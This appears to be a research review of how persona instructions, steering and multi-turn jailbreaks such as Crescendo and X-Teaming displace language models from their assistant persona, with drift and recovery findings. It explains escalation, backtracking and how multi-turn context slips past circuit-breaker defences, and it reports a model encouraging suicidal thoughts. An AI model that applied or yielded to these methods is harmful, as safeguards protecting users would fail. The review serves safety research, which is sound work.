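An instruction can also make a model easier to displace without producing any harmful answers by itself. In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026), a model instructed to be evil complied with none of the most harmful requests. Steering it along a certain direction raised compliance to 95%, compared with 45% when the same steering was applied to the ordinary assistant. The direction didn't carry evil content of its own, since the steered assistant's evilness score on questions about itself stayed at 1, the bottom of the scale. With the evil instruction and no steering, the score was 3.1. The instruction had therefore changed the model's persona in conversation while the model still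 refused harmful requests, so a test of those requests alone would have recorded no effect.

### Distance as a predictor of harm

The correlation of 0.39 to 0.52 between position on the axis and harm on the next turn comes from a set of short conversations. Lu and colleagues combined the 275 roles with 10 innocuous questions to produce 2,750 opening turns and recorded each reply's position on the axis. They then followed each opening with 440 harmful questions, one at a time, and calculated the share of harmful answers.

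The correlation understates how well a position near the assistant end of the axis predicts harmless answers. Openings near that end very rarely led to harmful answers, while openings far from it led to them at rates ranging from low to high. A correlation coefficient measures how closely points follow a straight line, so the wide spread far from the assistant end lowers it.

The correlation alone also doesn't show that distance causes harm, because the role instruction was still in the context when the harmful question arrived and could have produced both the distance and the harmful answer. The steering results are better evidence of causation, because pushing the activations back towards the assistant reduced harm while the instruction stayed the same.

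The roles of angel and demon show what the axis leaves out. Any role vector can be written as

r = d − s·Â + u

where  is the axis scaled to length 1, s is the distance from the default along it, and u is everything at right angles to it. An angel and a demon are both ancient, supernatural and grand in speech, and neither is a language model answering questions. These shared features give them a similar s. One is kind and the other cruel, but that difference lies mostly in u, which the position on the axis ignores.

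This is likely because the team built the axis by averaging over hundreds of roles. Averaging keeps what the roles have in common, which is that none of them is the default assistant, and partly cancels out traits that vary between them, such as kindness and cruelty. A better predictor of harm would combine distance along the axis with a measure of the character's morals.

### What the dose could be

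The length of a persona instruction seems to matter little. In *Too Nice to Tell the Truth*, Shah, Mishra and Silpasuwanchai (2026) gave 13 small open models 275 personas, each described in 50 to 100 words, and measured how often the models agreed with users' opinions. Nine of the models agreed more often when given more agreeable personas, with a correlation of up to 0.87 on Llama 3.1 8B. The choice of character thus had a large effect even though the descriptions were of roughly the same length. Personas can also make a model less sycophantic. Llama agreed with users 36% of the time as the default assistant but only 5% on average across the personas.

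Adding detail to a persona instruction does not reliably make it stronger either. Bhattacharyya, Singla and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Do Large Language Models Capture Human Personality?*, started with personas defined by age and gender, then added education, decision style and background one step at a time. On one 72-billion-parameter Qwen model, the average distance between the personas' activations fell from 14.4 to below 6, so the fuller descriptions made the personas more alike. Changing the prompt's length alone had little effect. The study did not measure the personas' distance from the default assistant, so the detailed personas could all have moved away from it together.

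The number of statements in a persona instruction is the closest equivalent to the number of examples in a prompt. Miehling and colleagues varied it for six small models on 32 traits, such as the belief that the ends justify the means, and measured the shift in yes-or-no answers. More statements generally moved the models further, but the more capable models levelled off after fewer statements, and extra statements sometimes reduced the effect on phi-3-medium. On a scale with a full range of 1, a single statement moved Llama 3 8B by an average of 0.22 towards a trait or 0.56 away from it. The model's starting point may explain part of this difference, because a model that already shows a trait strongly has little room to show more of it. The models date from 2024 or earlier, and the test covered self-description, not harmful behaviour.

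Intensity words such as "slightly" and "extremely" are another candidate. *Personality Traits in Large Language Models* (2023) used them to define nine levels of each trait, and *SAC* (2025) used five levels of intensity. In *PsyPlay* (2025), models scored lower on portraying characters when the instruction said "a bit" than when it said "very" or "extremely". The measure may be at fault, since a faint trait is harder for a judge to recognize even when the model portrays it correctly.

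Fitz, Romero and colleagues (2025), in *Psychometric Personality Shaping Modulates Capabilities and Safety in Language Models*, came closer to measuring safety at graded levels. They set traits to low, medium or high and tested models on multiple-choice questions about ethics, truthfulness and hazardous knowledge. Setting conscientiousness to low reduced the models' scores on safety tasks by 20 to 40 percentage points. But the low and high settings always used the word "extremely", and the medium setting also changed the default personality. The three levels therefore vary a trait from one extreme to the other, rather than increasing the pressure from none to strong.

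The remaining candidate is the distance between the requested character and the default. Yi, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Too Good to be Bad*, varied it in moral terms, with 200 fictional characters at each of four levels. They scored how faithfully leading models of 2025 played them, deducting points from 5 for each inconsistency:

| Type of character | Average score |
|---|---|
| Moral paragons | 3.21 |
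| Flawed but good | 3.14 |
| Egoists | 2.71 |
| Villains | 2.62 |

Most of the drop in scores came between flawed heroes and egoists, where characters begin to put themselves first. The models often replaced a villain's scheming with plain aggression. When an instruction asks for a character further from the assistant persona, the model may therefore move a smaller share of the way there. However, the scores measure acting in fiction, and a model that plays a villain poorly could still give harmful advice.

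Position on the Assistant Axis describes the model's state after the instruction has taken effect, not how much pressure the instruction applied, though it might seem a more precise measure of distance. The starting position also varies. In languages with less text on the web, Qwen 3 32B's default state is closer to the role-playing end of the English axis, so the same instruction might not need to move it as far.

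Some property of the instructions seems to carry over between models. Li and colleagues found that, under instructions, the ranking of personas by harmfulness was similar across their four models, with correlations between 0.71 and 0.96. Such a ranking could order instructions by strength, but it wouldn't show how much stronger one is than another.

None of these studies from 2025 and 2026 holds a character fixed, increases the strength of the instruction from zero, and measures both harmful answers and the loss of the AI identity. Success rates for persona modulation therefore compare no instruction with a full one, and give little information about the effect of instructions of intermediate strength.

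## Gradual escalation over several turns

Gradual escalation spreads pressure over a conversation, whereas a persona instruction applies it in one message. Each user message asks for a little more than the one before, and the request the model would refuse outright comes last or never appears in full. Researchers usually measure the pressure by the number of turns. Success rates rise as attackers get more turns, but at least part of the rise comes from having more chances to succeed, not from a growing effect on the model.

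### Why small requests can add up

Once a model has answered several mild questions about a dangerous subject, the conversation reads like one in which the assistant discusses that subject freely, so another answer is a likely continuation. Many-shot jailbreaking works in a similar way, except that the attacker writes the assistant's answers and they are harmful from the start. In a gradual escalation, the model writes them itself, and the early ones are harmless. (Conversations can also drift with no attacker steering them.)

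Post-training may protect less well against gradual escalation. Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026) note in *MT-JailBench* that many safety mechanisms work best when a single message makes the harmful aim explicit. If no message does, each request can look acceptable by itself, even though the replies together give the user what a direct request would not have produced.

### Crescendo in 2024

The best-known method of this kind is Crescendo, which Russinovich, Salem and Eldan (2024), in *Great, Now Write an Article About That*, automated by having GPT-4 write the user's messages. Their main test used 50 harmful tasks, with ten separate runs per task and at most ten turns per run. When the target refused, the program deleted that exchange from the conversation and tried another message, a step called backtracking. GPT-4 also judged the replies. For comparison, the team ran its own version of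 many-shot jailbreaking:

| Target and method | Average success per run | Tasks with at least one success in ten runs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, Crescendo | 56.2% | 98% |
| GPT-4, many-shot | 37.0% | 86% |
| Gemini Pro, Crescendo | 82.6% | 100% |
| Gemini Pro, many-shot | 35.4% | 88% |

Both targets date from 2023, so the rates are out of date. The difference between the columns still matters, because escalation failed in nearly half of the runs against GPT-4, and a reader who sees only the 98% might think it almost always worked.

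On another set of 15 tasks, the shortest success in ten runs usually took two or three turns, although one task took ten turns on Claude 3. These are minimums, so a typical run took longer. In 13 of the 75 combinations of task and model, the shortest success came on the first turn, before any escalation.

Russinovich and colleagues also tested what the earlier turns contribute. They used a mild three-message conversation that ends with Llama 2 70B writing a paragraph containing a swear word. They estimated compliance from the probability that the reply would begin with "Sure" rather than "I", which usually opened a refusal.

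| Messages in the conversation | Estimated compliance with the last one |
|---|---|
| Second only | 36.2% |
| First and second | 99.99% |
| Second and third | 17.3% |
| All three | 99.9% |
| First, second and a more explicit third | below 1% |

Leaving out the first message cut compliance with the third from 99.9% to 17.3%. But the earlier context did not increase compliance with a more explicit version of the final request, so it had made one particular wording acceptable without stopping refusals in general.

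The team then added the model's previous reply to the context one sentence at a time. Estimated compliance rose as the reply grew, except where a sentence noted that the word was controversial. The estimate still reached 100% after they removed the most influential sentence. This is close to a dose–response measurement, because only the amount of text changed, but it covers one conversation with one model.

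### Success by number of turns

*MultiBreak* (Song, Liu and colleagues, 2026) provides the largest set of conversations for studying the effect of length, with 10,389 scripts of two to six user messages covering 2,665 harmful aims. The scripts' advantage over single-message attacks on the same aims grew with the number of turns. In the categories where single messages worked least well, six-turn scripts did up to 44.8 percentage points better.

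The scripts behind this apparent dose–response curve were not a fair sample. Song and colleagues kept a newly written script only if it succeeded in at least 75% of its trials across four open models and two judges. A different model wrote the single-message attacks. The comparison therefore mixes the effect of length with those of selection and authorship.

A smaller test used 50 new requests and does not seem to have involved this selection:

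| Model | Original request alone | 2–6 turns | 7–10 turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 14.0% | 16.8% | 17.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8.0% | 20.8% | 14.8% |
| Qwen3 8B | 8.0% | 14.8% | 16.8% |

Using several messages instead of one raised the rate of harmful answers on every model, but using a long conversation instead of a short one made little difference on two models and lowered the rate on the third. The long scripts strayed further from the original request, perhaps because the model that wrote them had trained mainly on conversations of two to six turns. On the selected scripts, Llama 3.1 8B had given harmful answers 63% or 68% of the time, depending on the judge.

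Putting 128 examples in one prompt hardly affected GPT-OSS-20B, but the model was less resistant to multi-turn conversations. It gave harmful answers to 36.5% of another set of scripts on the first attempt, according to one judge, and GPT-5 did so for 32.4%. The team had developed these scripts against GPT-OSS-20B, which probably raised that model's rate.

Wei, Lee and Erichson (2026), in *Multiple Turns, Short Horizons*, provide figures for newer models. They ran an automated attack called X-Teaming on 159 harmful requests for five turns, then continued the failed conversations for up to five more. The last column follows from the other two:

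| Model | Success within 5 turns | Success within 10 turns | Share of the failures that later succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 80.5% | 90.6% | 52% |
| Qwen3 30B | 67.9% | 81.1% | 41% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 46.5% | 54.7% | 15% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 23.9% | 34.0% | 13% |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 15.1% | 18.2% | 4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 13.8% | 22.0% | 10% |

On every model, the success rate was lower in the second five turns than in the first five. The pressure may stop building after a few turns. But the requests that remain after five turns are also the harder ones, so the rate could fall even if each extra turn made every request more likely to succeed.

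The rule for ending a conversation creates a further problem because it makes length depend on the outcome. *PSYCHOPASS* (Ozmen and Majumdar, 2026) generated 7,525 Crescendo conversations with four open models, each ending as soon as the judge found a success or after eight turns. Of these, 69.6% succeeded, after 3.3 turns on average, and the rest ran to the eighth turn.

Of the 2,926 conversations that reached a sixth turn, only 21.9% succeeded. Because of the stopping rule, nearly all the shorter ones must have succeeded. A plot of success against conversation length would therefore make long conversations look safe. A plot of the share of conversations that have succeeded by each turn would use the same data but give the opposite impression, because that share can never fall. Neither plot would measure the effect of adding a turn.

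The same problem nearly led Ozmen and Majumdar to a false finding. They used separate text encoders to turn each message into a point in space, then tried to predict the outcome from the path the conversation traced. Their classifier scored 0.99 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance, but it was mostly detecting conversation length. When they used only the first six turns of conversations that lasted at least that long, the score fell to between 0.65 and 0.70. With only the first two turns, it was 0.61. The opening of a conversation therefore contains some information about how it will end, though the test covered only one attack method and relied on one judge.

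### Method, budget and judge

Published methods of escalation differ in how many turns they take, how often they retry and whether they can start again after a failure. Zhang and colleagues ran five of them on the same 159 harmful requests under two budgets. The full budget followed each method's original design, with up to 50 exchanges with the target. The limited one allowed ten exchanges, three retries per turn and no restarts. The team also recounted the successes, accepting only replies that three different judges all considered harmful. These are the results for GPT-5, a model from 2025:

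| Method | Full budget, own judge | Limited budget, own judge | Limited budget, all three judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of Attack | 81.1% | 45.9% | 11.3% |
| Foot-in-the-Door | 71.1% | 65.4% | 7.6% |
| X-Teaming | 56.6% | 31.8% | 25.2% |
| ActorBreaker | 35.2% | 15.1% | 10.7% |
| Crescendo | 24.1% | 24.8% | 18.3% |

Crescendo rose from last place to second, and Foot-in-the-Door fell from second place to last. Chain of Attack's success rate dropped 35 points when the budget shrank and another 35 when the judging became stricter. Changing the budget moved Crescendo's success rate by no more than about five points on any of the four models tested, and on GPT-5 the rate was the same with a fifth as many exchanges.

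The limited budget cuts turns, retries and restarts together, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of turns. It does show that a success rate means little unless the reader knows the budget and the judge.

The team next took Crescendo apart and replaced one component at a time with its counterpart from another method. The component that writes the user's messages made the most difference, while the rules for rewording a failed message or restarting mattered less. The methods that did best under strict conditions, Crescendo and X-Teaming, both write each message after reading the target's last reply. Their advantage may come from adapting to the target, which is different from both the number of turns and the number of retries. (The ability of the attacking model relative to the target may matter too.)

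### What retries can do on their own

Retries can produce a smooth, law-like curve even if nothing accumulates in the context. Suppose that a request succeeds with probability p on each try, and that every try starts from a fresh conversation. The probability of at least one success in k tries is

1 − (1 − p)^k

The second term is the probability that every try fails, which shrinks exponentially as k grows. Once it is small, the negative logarithm of the success probability is almost equal to it, and so shrinks exponentially too.

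Yet several teams had found that the negative logarithm of the *average* success rate over many requests follows a power law in the number of tries. In *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) attribute the mismatch to differences in difficulty between requests. The easy requests succeed within a few tries, and after that the average depends on the hard ones that remain.

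For example, if every request has a p = 50% chance of success on each try, the share still without a success halves with each try. If p is instead spread evenly between 0 and 100%, the average success rate on the first try is still 50%, but the share without a success after k tries is the average of (1 − p)^k over that range. This equals 1/(k + 1), which is close to a power law with an exponent of 1.

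| Tries | Still without a success, all requests equal | Still without a success, difficulty spread evenly |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 4 | 6.3% | 20% |
| 16 | 0.0015% | 5.9% |
| 64 | practically 0% | 1.5% |

More generally, the exponent depends only on how many requests have a p close to zero. If their density there is proportional to p^(b−1), then for large k

−log(average success rate) ∝ k^(−b)

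When b is small, many requests are nearly impossible and the decline is slow. Schaeffer and colleagues also prove the converse, that under mild conditions a power law in the average implies a distribution of this shape near zero.

They checked the explanation on existing data from repeated attacks on Claude, GPT-4, Gemini and Llama 3 8B, using 159 harmful requests. Each request followed an exponential curve, as expected. The averages across requests followed power laws on every model except Llama 3 8B, where the average fell faster. Attackers had eventually succeeded with every request on that model, so there was no group of nearly impossible requests to slow the average's fall.

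The MultiBreak scripts show the effect of retries with the number of turns held fixed. On Llama 3.1 8B, the share of scripts with at least one success was 68.2% after one try, 91.3% after five and 93.8% after ten, according to the judge that agreed better with human raters on that model. If all the scripts had been equally likely to succeed, the share after five tries would have been 99.7%. The many-shot comparison on GPT-4 shows the same pattern. Ten runs succeeded on 86% of the tasks, but would have succeeded on 99% if every run had had a 37% chance.

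Retrying the same prompt adds no pressure because the model's context doesn't change. The model is as likely to give a harmful answer on the fiftieth try as on the first, though an attacker who tries fifty times is more likely to get at least one. The success rate after many tries is therefore a useful measure of the risk from an attacker with unlimited tries, but it doesn't measure how much pressure it takes to displace the assistant persona.

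Backtracking lets an attacker delete messages the model refused and try again, so a transcript that shows five turns may have taken ten messages. Russinovich and colleagues varied the number of backtracking steps allowed against GPT-4 and found that some tasks succeeded every time without any, while others depended on them heavily. Allowing more turns only partly made up for allowing fewer backtracking steps.

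(The many-shot power law can't come from retries, because Anil and colleagues measured the probability of a fixed answer directly, though averaging over unequal questions may still have affected its shape.)

### Telling the explanations apart

A curve that rises with the number of turns can reflect accumulated context, gradualness or repeated attempts, and each explanation needs its own control.

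Gradual escalation can succeed more often than a single direct request simply because it allows more attempts. If each turn had a 20% chance of success regardless of what came before, 83% of conversations would succeed within eight turns. To control for this, an experimenter can give the direct request as many independent tries as the conversation has turns. Using a fixed script with no backtracking and judging only the final reply avoids the problem entirely.

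Measuring the effect of accumulated context requires keeping the final message the same while changing the earlier conversation. Wei and colleagues did something close to this with successful attacks of up to five turns. They removed the earliest user messages, sent the rest in a new conversation and let the target model write new replies. In conversations of three turns or more, the last 50% to 60% of the messages were enough on average to reach about the same score. In more than half of the successful two-turn attacks, the final message worked on its own.

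An attack that took five turns may therefore have applied only two or three turns of useful pressure. This count could be too high or too low for a particular conversation, because a replay with messages removed can succeed or fail by chance, and searching for the shortest replay that works favours lucky successes. Wei and colleagues add that the removed messages may still have helped the attacker work out what to ask later, in which case they informed the attacker without changing the model's state.

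Deleting turns also shortens the prompt, and length alone can affect refusals. A better control replaces the model's earlier replies with other text of the same length. *What if LLMs Ate Their Words* (2026) includes such a control in a study of ordinary tasks, where the user reveals the instructions piece by piece. It keeps the user's messages fixed during the replay, so any change in the outcome must come from the model's side of the conversation.

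Gradual escalation depends on the order and spacing of the steps, so a test of it should compare a steadily escalating conversation with one that has the same number of turns and about the same amount of text, but with the messages shuffled or all equally strong. If escalation matters, the escalating version should displace the persona more often. Li, Wulianghai and colleagues (2026) report in *SoK*, a survey of multi-turn attacks that includes experiments, that success depended more on how an attacker organized the requests across turns than on matched increases in context length or number of queries. This is the best evidence that escalation adds something beyond more text and more attempts. It doesn't establish that smaller steps are better, since a well-organized conversation can differ from a poorly organized one in several ways.

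### Inside the model during escalation

*A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks* (Bullwinkel, Russinovich and colleagues, 2025) examines how a model's activations change as turns accumulate. It compares Llama 3 8B with a version protected by circuit breakers, a form of fine-tuning that disrupts the model's internal representation of harmful content so that the model can't continue producing it. In earlier tests, this defence had cut the average success rate of unfamiliar single-message attacks to 3.8%.

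The team ran automated Crescendo attacks for ten harmful objectives, with 20 attempts per objective on each model and up to ten turns and ten backtracking steps per attempt. Another language model scored the attacks, rating 64.2% as successful on the original model and 54.2% on the protected one. The defence had much less effect on conversations than on single messages. Its effect also varied by objective, with the success rate falling from 55.6% to 7.1% for one weapons request but rising from 52.9% to 62.5% for another.

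These rates are less precise than they look. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that the automated scorer's results did not always match their own definition of success. Most of the published rates are not multiples of 5%, as they would be if all 20 runs had been counted, so the team apparently left some runs out. For the detailed analysis, they carried out five attacks by hand and checked that each had worked.

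They trained classifiers on single-message examples to distinguish the activations for harmful replies from those for harmless ones. The classifiers were at least 99.7% accurate on new examples of the same kind. They then fed the final harmful reply from each of the five conversations back to the model with different amounts of the preceding conversation. The reply's wording stayed the same, so any difference in its activations had to come from the context.

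As the team included more turns, the classifiers labelled less of the reply as harmful. The biggest drop usually came with the first additional turn. When the team replaced the conversation with a direct request, the classifiers labelled much more of the same reply as harmful. The model seems to represent the same text as less harmful when it follows a series of innocent questions. This would explain why a defence that relies on detecting harmful representations isn't triggered.

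The classifiers may be detecting some other difference between conversations and single messages. All five attacks succeeded, so the results don't show whether the activations differ when an attack fails.

Two further tests qualify the idea that the model is following its own example. In one, the team pasted the whole conversation into a single user message, which removed the markers showing that the assistant had written the replies. The activations hardly changed, and the model generally still complied. In the other, the team prevented the final reply from drawing on the model's earlier answers. The classifiers then labelled more of the reply as harmful in some conversations, but in others this made little difference, and the user's messages seemed to have most of the influence. For this model, the content of the earlier text mattered more than who wrote it, though the contrast between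 Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.1 suggests that this varies between models.

These results also leave open whether escalation displaces the assistant persona at all. A model that treats each request as an innocent question may still be answering as the same helpful assistant and only misjudging what it is being asked to do. The judges in these studies didn't check the model's identity. If the persona stays in place, the model should still give its usual answers about who it is after a successful attack, and its position on the Assistant Axis should change little from turn to turn.

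## Drift without an attacker, and whether the model returns

A conversation can also move a model away from the assistant persona when nobody is trying to displace it. To find out which conversations do this, Lu and colleagues simulated four common kinds: coding help, writing help, therapy-like talk and philosophical discussion about AI. The targets were the same three open models as in their steering experiments, without a system prompt, and Kimi K2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 played the user. For each kind of conversation, they invented five users with short backstories and had a language model write 20 topics per user. That gave 100 conversations of up to 15 turns for each pairing of a target model with a model playing the user.

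During coding and writing, all three target models drifted slightly but stayed within the assistant's usual range on the Assistant Axis. During therapy-like and philosophical conversations, they moved much further towards the role-playing end, whichever model played the user. In one simulated conversation with a distressed user, Llama 3.3 70B drifted until it encouraged suicidal thoughts.

The team also grouped the user messages by meaning. Tasks with a clear scope, technical questions, editing requests and how-to requests kept the models near their default. Questions about the model's own workings, demands to describe its inner experience, emotional disclosures and requests for a particular author's voice moved them away from it. A writing session can therefore include messages with opposite effects, such as editing requests and requests for an author's voice.

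### The latest message or the whole conversation

Lu and colleagues then tried to predict each reply's position on the axis from the meaning of the user message just before it, using 15,000 messages per target model. The message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in position, but only 10% of the variation in how far the model had moved since its previous reply.

If the effects of successive messages added up, the latest message would probably predict the model's latest movement well and its position poorly, because its position would be the sum of all its movements so far. The results show the opposite, which fits better with a model whose position depends mainly on what the user has just written. In that case, the fifteenth message of a philosophical conversation would displace the model about as far if it came first.

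A model with no memory of earlier turns could produce both figures. Suppose the latest message alone explains 65% of the variation in position. If successive messages were unrelated, it would explain about 33% of the variation in movement. But users tend to stay on a subject, and if the effects of neighbouring messages had a correlation of 0.56, that 33% would fall to 10%.

However, the regression doesn't rule out memory, because the user's message depends on the conversation so far. People write things ten turns into a discussion of machine consciousness that they wouldn't open with, so the message also indicates how far the conversation has gone. Lu and colleagues note this problem. Sending identical messages after different conversations would avoid it.

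Beckmann and Butlin came close to this when they edited stored activations. They left the text of the conversation unchanged, and changing the activations from the model's earlier replies by about 15% was enough to restore the assistant's identity. In another experiment on the same conversation, they held Qwen 3 32B near the assistant end while it wrote, but not while it read. This barely changed its activations during the user's messages. The persona therefore seems to be inactive while the model reads, and the model seems to reconstruct it for each reply, partly from its earlier replies. Beckmann and Butlin call both results preliminary.

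The earlier conversation may matter most when the latest message could be answered in more than one persona. "Who are you?" is such a message, whereas a request to fix a bug calls for an assistant whatever came before. This would reconcile the results from editing activations with those from the regression, but it is still a conjecture.

### How much carries over between turns

Simhi, Barez and colleagues (2026), in *Old Habits Die Hard*, measured how strongly one reply affects the next. They looked at refusals, factual errors and sycophancy in simulated conversations, not at personas. For each behaviour, they added two probabilities:

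T = P(present now | present last turn) + P(absent now | absent last turn)

T is 1 if the previous reply makes no difference. It averaged 1.31 across three open models and was highest for refusals, at about 1.58. If only the previous turn matters, an influence is multiplied by T − 1 every turn, so for refusals about 7% of it would remain after five turns.

These values probably overstate the carryover. The team had arranged the questions so that each resembled the one before, and a model may refuse two similar questions for the same reason. When they shuffled the questions, the effect largely disappeared. They also compared Llama 3.1 8B's replies to the same questions after different previous behaviour. In that comparison, the two probabilities added up to 1.17 and 1.05 on the two refusal datasets, and to between 1.03 and 1.20 on the others. The previous turn had much more influence than the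 turns before it.

### Coding sessions and early drift

*ContextEcho* qualifies the finding that coding keeps a model near its default. This benchmark uses 57 real sessions with coding agents, some more than a thousand turns long. At chosen points, the experimenters copy the conversation, announce a change of subject, ask an unrelated question and discard the copy, so the questions cannot influence the original session. A judge rates how assistant-like each answer is, from 0 to 3.

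With one long session as the context, 17 of 23 models scored at least 0.30 points lower than they did with meaningless filler of the same length. Typically, a model that claims no preferences in a fresh chat names Python as its favourite programming language after the session. The change is mild and doesn't contradict Lu and colleagues, who measured activations during the coding and did not ask personal questions afterwards.

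The drift often appeared by the first measurement and did not grow steadily as the session got longer. It persisted after compaction, in which an agent replaces older parts of the conversation with a summary, and announcing a new subject did not return the model to its default. Shuffled text and text from unrelated sessions had similar effects, so the cause may be the general style of such sessions rather than the history of a particular one.

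One short exchange reminding the model of its role restored the scores of nearly all the models tested. Control exchanges suggested that this worked mostly by changing the tone of the conversation, and less through the content of the reminder.

### Drift back towards the default

Earlier work on drift mostly concerned roles assigned by a prompt. Kenneth Li and colleagues (2024) reported significant drift within eight rounds when Llama 2 70B talked to itself. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) explains that Li's group suspected the system prompt loses influence as the conversation takes up more of the model's attention. The eight-round figure therefore measures how soon one old model stopped following an instruction, not how long it takes to lose the assistant persona.

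Drift of this kind can bring a model closer to its default. In *Persistent Personas?*, replies from models with assigned personas came to resemble the same models' ordinary replies over long dialogues. *Stable Personas* (2026) tested seven models and found that their self-descriptions stayed in character throughout a conversation while the character became less visible in what they wrote, so a questionnaire alone would have missed the decline.

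*The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?* (2026) examines what happens when an agent loses the system-level instruction for its persona but keeps the conversation. In one example, the agent had been chatting on Discord as "Paul". After an ordinary greeting, it referred to Paul as someone else and denied that it could talk to the user on Discord. When the user contradicted it, the agent resumed replying as Paul. The earlier conversation made the persona easy to bring back, even though it had not been enough to keep the persona in place.

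These findings would follow if the assistant persona were a basin of attraction, pulling the model back when it drifts. They would also follow without any such pull, if an instruction lost its influence and the model then behaved as it ordinarily does.

### Where conversations settle

*Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (Ko and Geiping, 2026) provides direct evidence of attractors. Ko and Geiping had models debate 20 controversial topics for 20 turns, either with copies of themselves or with different models. They used a text encoder to convert each reply into a point in space, then removed the effect of the topic. In debates between copies, the replies started in a shared region and moved towards a different region for each model.

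Ko and Geiping support this with a separation score. It divides the average squared distance between a model's final replies and those of its nearest neighbour by the spread of the model's own final replies. The score was above 1 for every model, which they take as evidence of separate basins. But the formula can be rewritten as

S = 1 + (W_B + d²)/W_A

where W_A and W_B are the spreads of the two models' replies and d is the distance between their centres. S is therefore always above 1. Two models with equal spreads and the same centre would score 2, and half of the eight models scored less than that. Better evidence comes from repeated runs, which ended in similar regions, and from neutral discussions without assigned sides, in which the models still separated.

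When different models debated each other, Claude Haiku 4.5 influenced its partners more than they influenced it, and they picked up some of its habits, such as commenting on the debate itself. GPT-4.1 nano was easily influenced. In the best-known example of models drifting into a shared state, which Anthropic reported in 2025, more than 90% of conversations between copies of Claude Opus 4 went from philosophy to mutual gratitude and then to near-wordless symbols. One proposed explanation is that each copy slightly exaggerates the other's tendencies.

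The users in Lu and colleagues' simulations were also models, so this kind of exaggeration could account for some of the drift they saw. Results were similar with three different simulated users, so the drift is unlikely to come from one simulated user's habits, but conversations with people could still go differently.

### A test of return

Finding where conversations end up is only half of what it takes to identify an attractor. The other half is to disturb the model and see whether it comes back. For the assistant persona, such a test could have four steps:

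1. Send a fixed series of messages that push the model away from its default, stopping after 2, 4, 8 or 16 turns in different conversations.
2. Switch to a fixed series of ordinary requests and continue for at least as many turns.
3. At every turn, record the position on the Assistant Axis and put identity questions to a copy of the conversation, as *ContextEcho* does.
4. Repeat the ordinary requests after neutral conversations of the same length.

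It is an open question whether the model returns to its assistant persona when the pressure stops but the pushing messages and its replies are still in the context. To test this, the experimenter has to leave those messages and replies in place, because deleting them would put the model in the same state as if it had never read them.

If only the latest message determines the model's persona, the model should return to the assistant persona at the first ordinary request. If the whole conversation counts, the return should take longer, but a slow return would not prove there is a basin. Suppose the log-odds of a displaced reply start at −4, each pushing turn adds 1, and each ordinary turn subtracts 1. After eight pushing turns, the log-odds are +4, and the model needs four ordinary turns to get back to even chances. At that point, pushing turns outnumber ordinary turns by four, just as they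 did when the model first reached even chances, so it returns along the same path it took out.

A model shows hysteresis if its path back differs from its path out, so that it stays displaced at a net dose that was originally too small to displace it. *Controlling Long-Horizon Behavior in Language Model Agents with Explicit State Dynamics* (2026) measures hysteresis as the area between the two paths. The area was 0 without memory, 4.36 with simple memory and 21.19 with the strongest inertia. These measurements are of a mood variable that the researchers added to an agent, so they illustrate the method but are not evidence about personas.

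No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have run the full test on the assistant persona. Several have run parts of it or measured recovery from other kinds of displacement.

### Recovery from false claims

The closest is by Shnaidman (2026), in *Reset Is Not Recovery*, who tested whether models return to their original answers after a user stops insisting on a wrong one. The user argued for the wrong answer with increasing force over several turns, then asked the model to ignore the earlier pressure and answer from factual knowledge. Shnaidman used 500 questions from each of two sets, TruthfulQA, which covers popular misconceptions, and MMLU-Pro, which has harder questions on many subjects. These are some of the average probabilities of the wrong answer:

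| Model and question set | No pressure | After pressure | After the request to ignore it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, MMLU-Pro | 9.1% | 92.5% | 72.6% |
| Mistral 7B, MMLU-Pro | 9.1% | 91.5% | 75.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, MMLU-Pro | 8.1% | 97.1% | 34.3% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, TruthfulQA | 9.6% | 92.6% | 10.7% |

Qwen2.5 7B recovered almost completely on one set of questions but not on the other, even though the pressure had moved it about equally far on both. The distance a model moves is therefore a poor predictor of whether it will return.

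Shnaidman compared several ways of restoring the original answers across 14 combinations of model and question set, using seven small open models from 2023 and 2024. By a strict standard, asking the model to ignore the pressure and having the user admit the mistake each worked in 2 of the 14 combinations, and having the model check its own answer worked in 3. Replacing the conversation with a neutral summary worked in 11, and deleting the pressure worked in all 14, as expected.

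On average, the wrong answer remained 30 percentage points more likely than without pressure. The controls suggest that the pressure itself caused this. Neutral conversations of the same length left no such gap, and merely mentioning the wrong answer left a gap of 5 to 17 points.

In the five combinations with large remaining effects, Shnaidman also removed the pressure one turn at a time, starting with the strongest. The request to ignore the pressure stayed in place.

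| Pressure left in the conversation | Remaining gap in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Weak, medium and strong | 46.2 |
| Weak and medium | 40.8 |
| Weak only | 27.8 |
| None | 0.1 |

The weak turn alone accounted for 60% of the gap, so the effect was far from proportional to the number of turns. Because the model's own answers remained in the conversation, the experiment can't show whether the model was still yielding to the user or staying consistent with those answers. The final question also came right after the request, with no ordinary conversation in between, so the experiment measures any return to the assistant persona at only one point.

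### Recovery from harmful answers and trained personas

For harmful answers, the evidence comes from 597 conversations in which students tried to make Minerva 7B, an Italian model, misbehave (Sorokoletova, Giarrusso and colleagues, *Learning from Mistakes*, 2026). The model gave at least one unsafe reply in 202 of them, and in 87 of those it later gave a safe one. When it recovered, unsafe stretches lasted 1.6 turns on average and the safe stretches after them lasted 3.7. When a larger model judged the replies, the averages were 2.1 and 2.3.

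These numbers are weak evidence of how long displacement lasts. The students usually moved on to another task once an attack had worked, so many conversations ended before the model could recover. In the others, a safe reply could mean that the model had recovered or only that the student had asked for something harmless.

Berczi, Kim and colleagues (*In-context learning alone can induce weird generalisation*) studied displacement and return in different settings. They put harmless biographical facts about Hitler, written as questions and answers, into the context of Llama 3.3 70B. After about six facts, the model identified as Hitler half the time, and its answers to unrelated questions also became less aligned.

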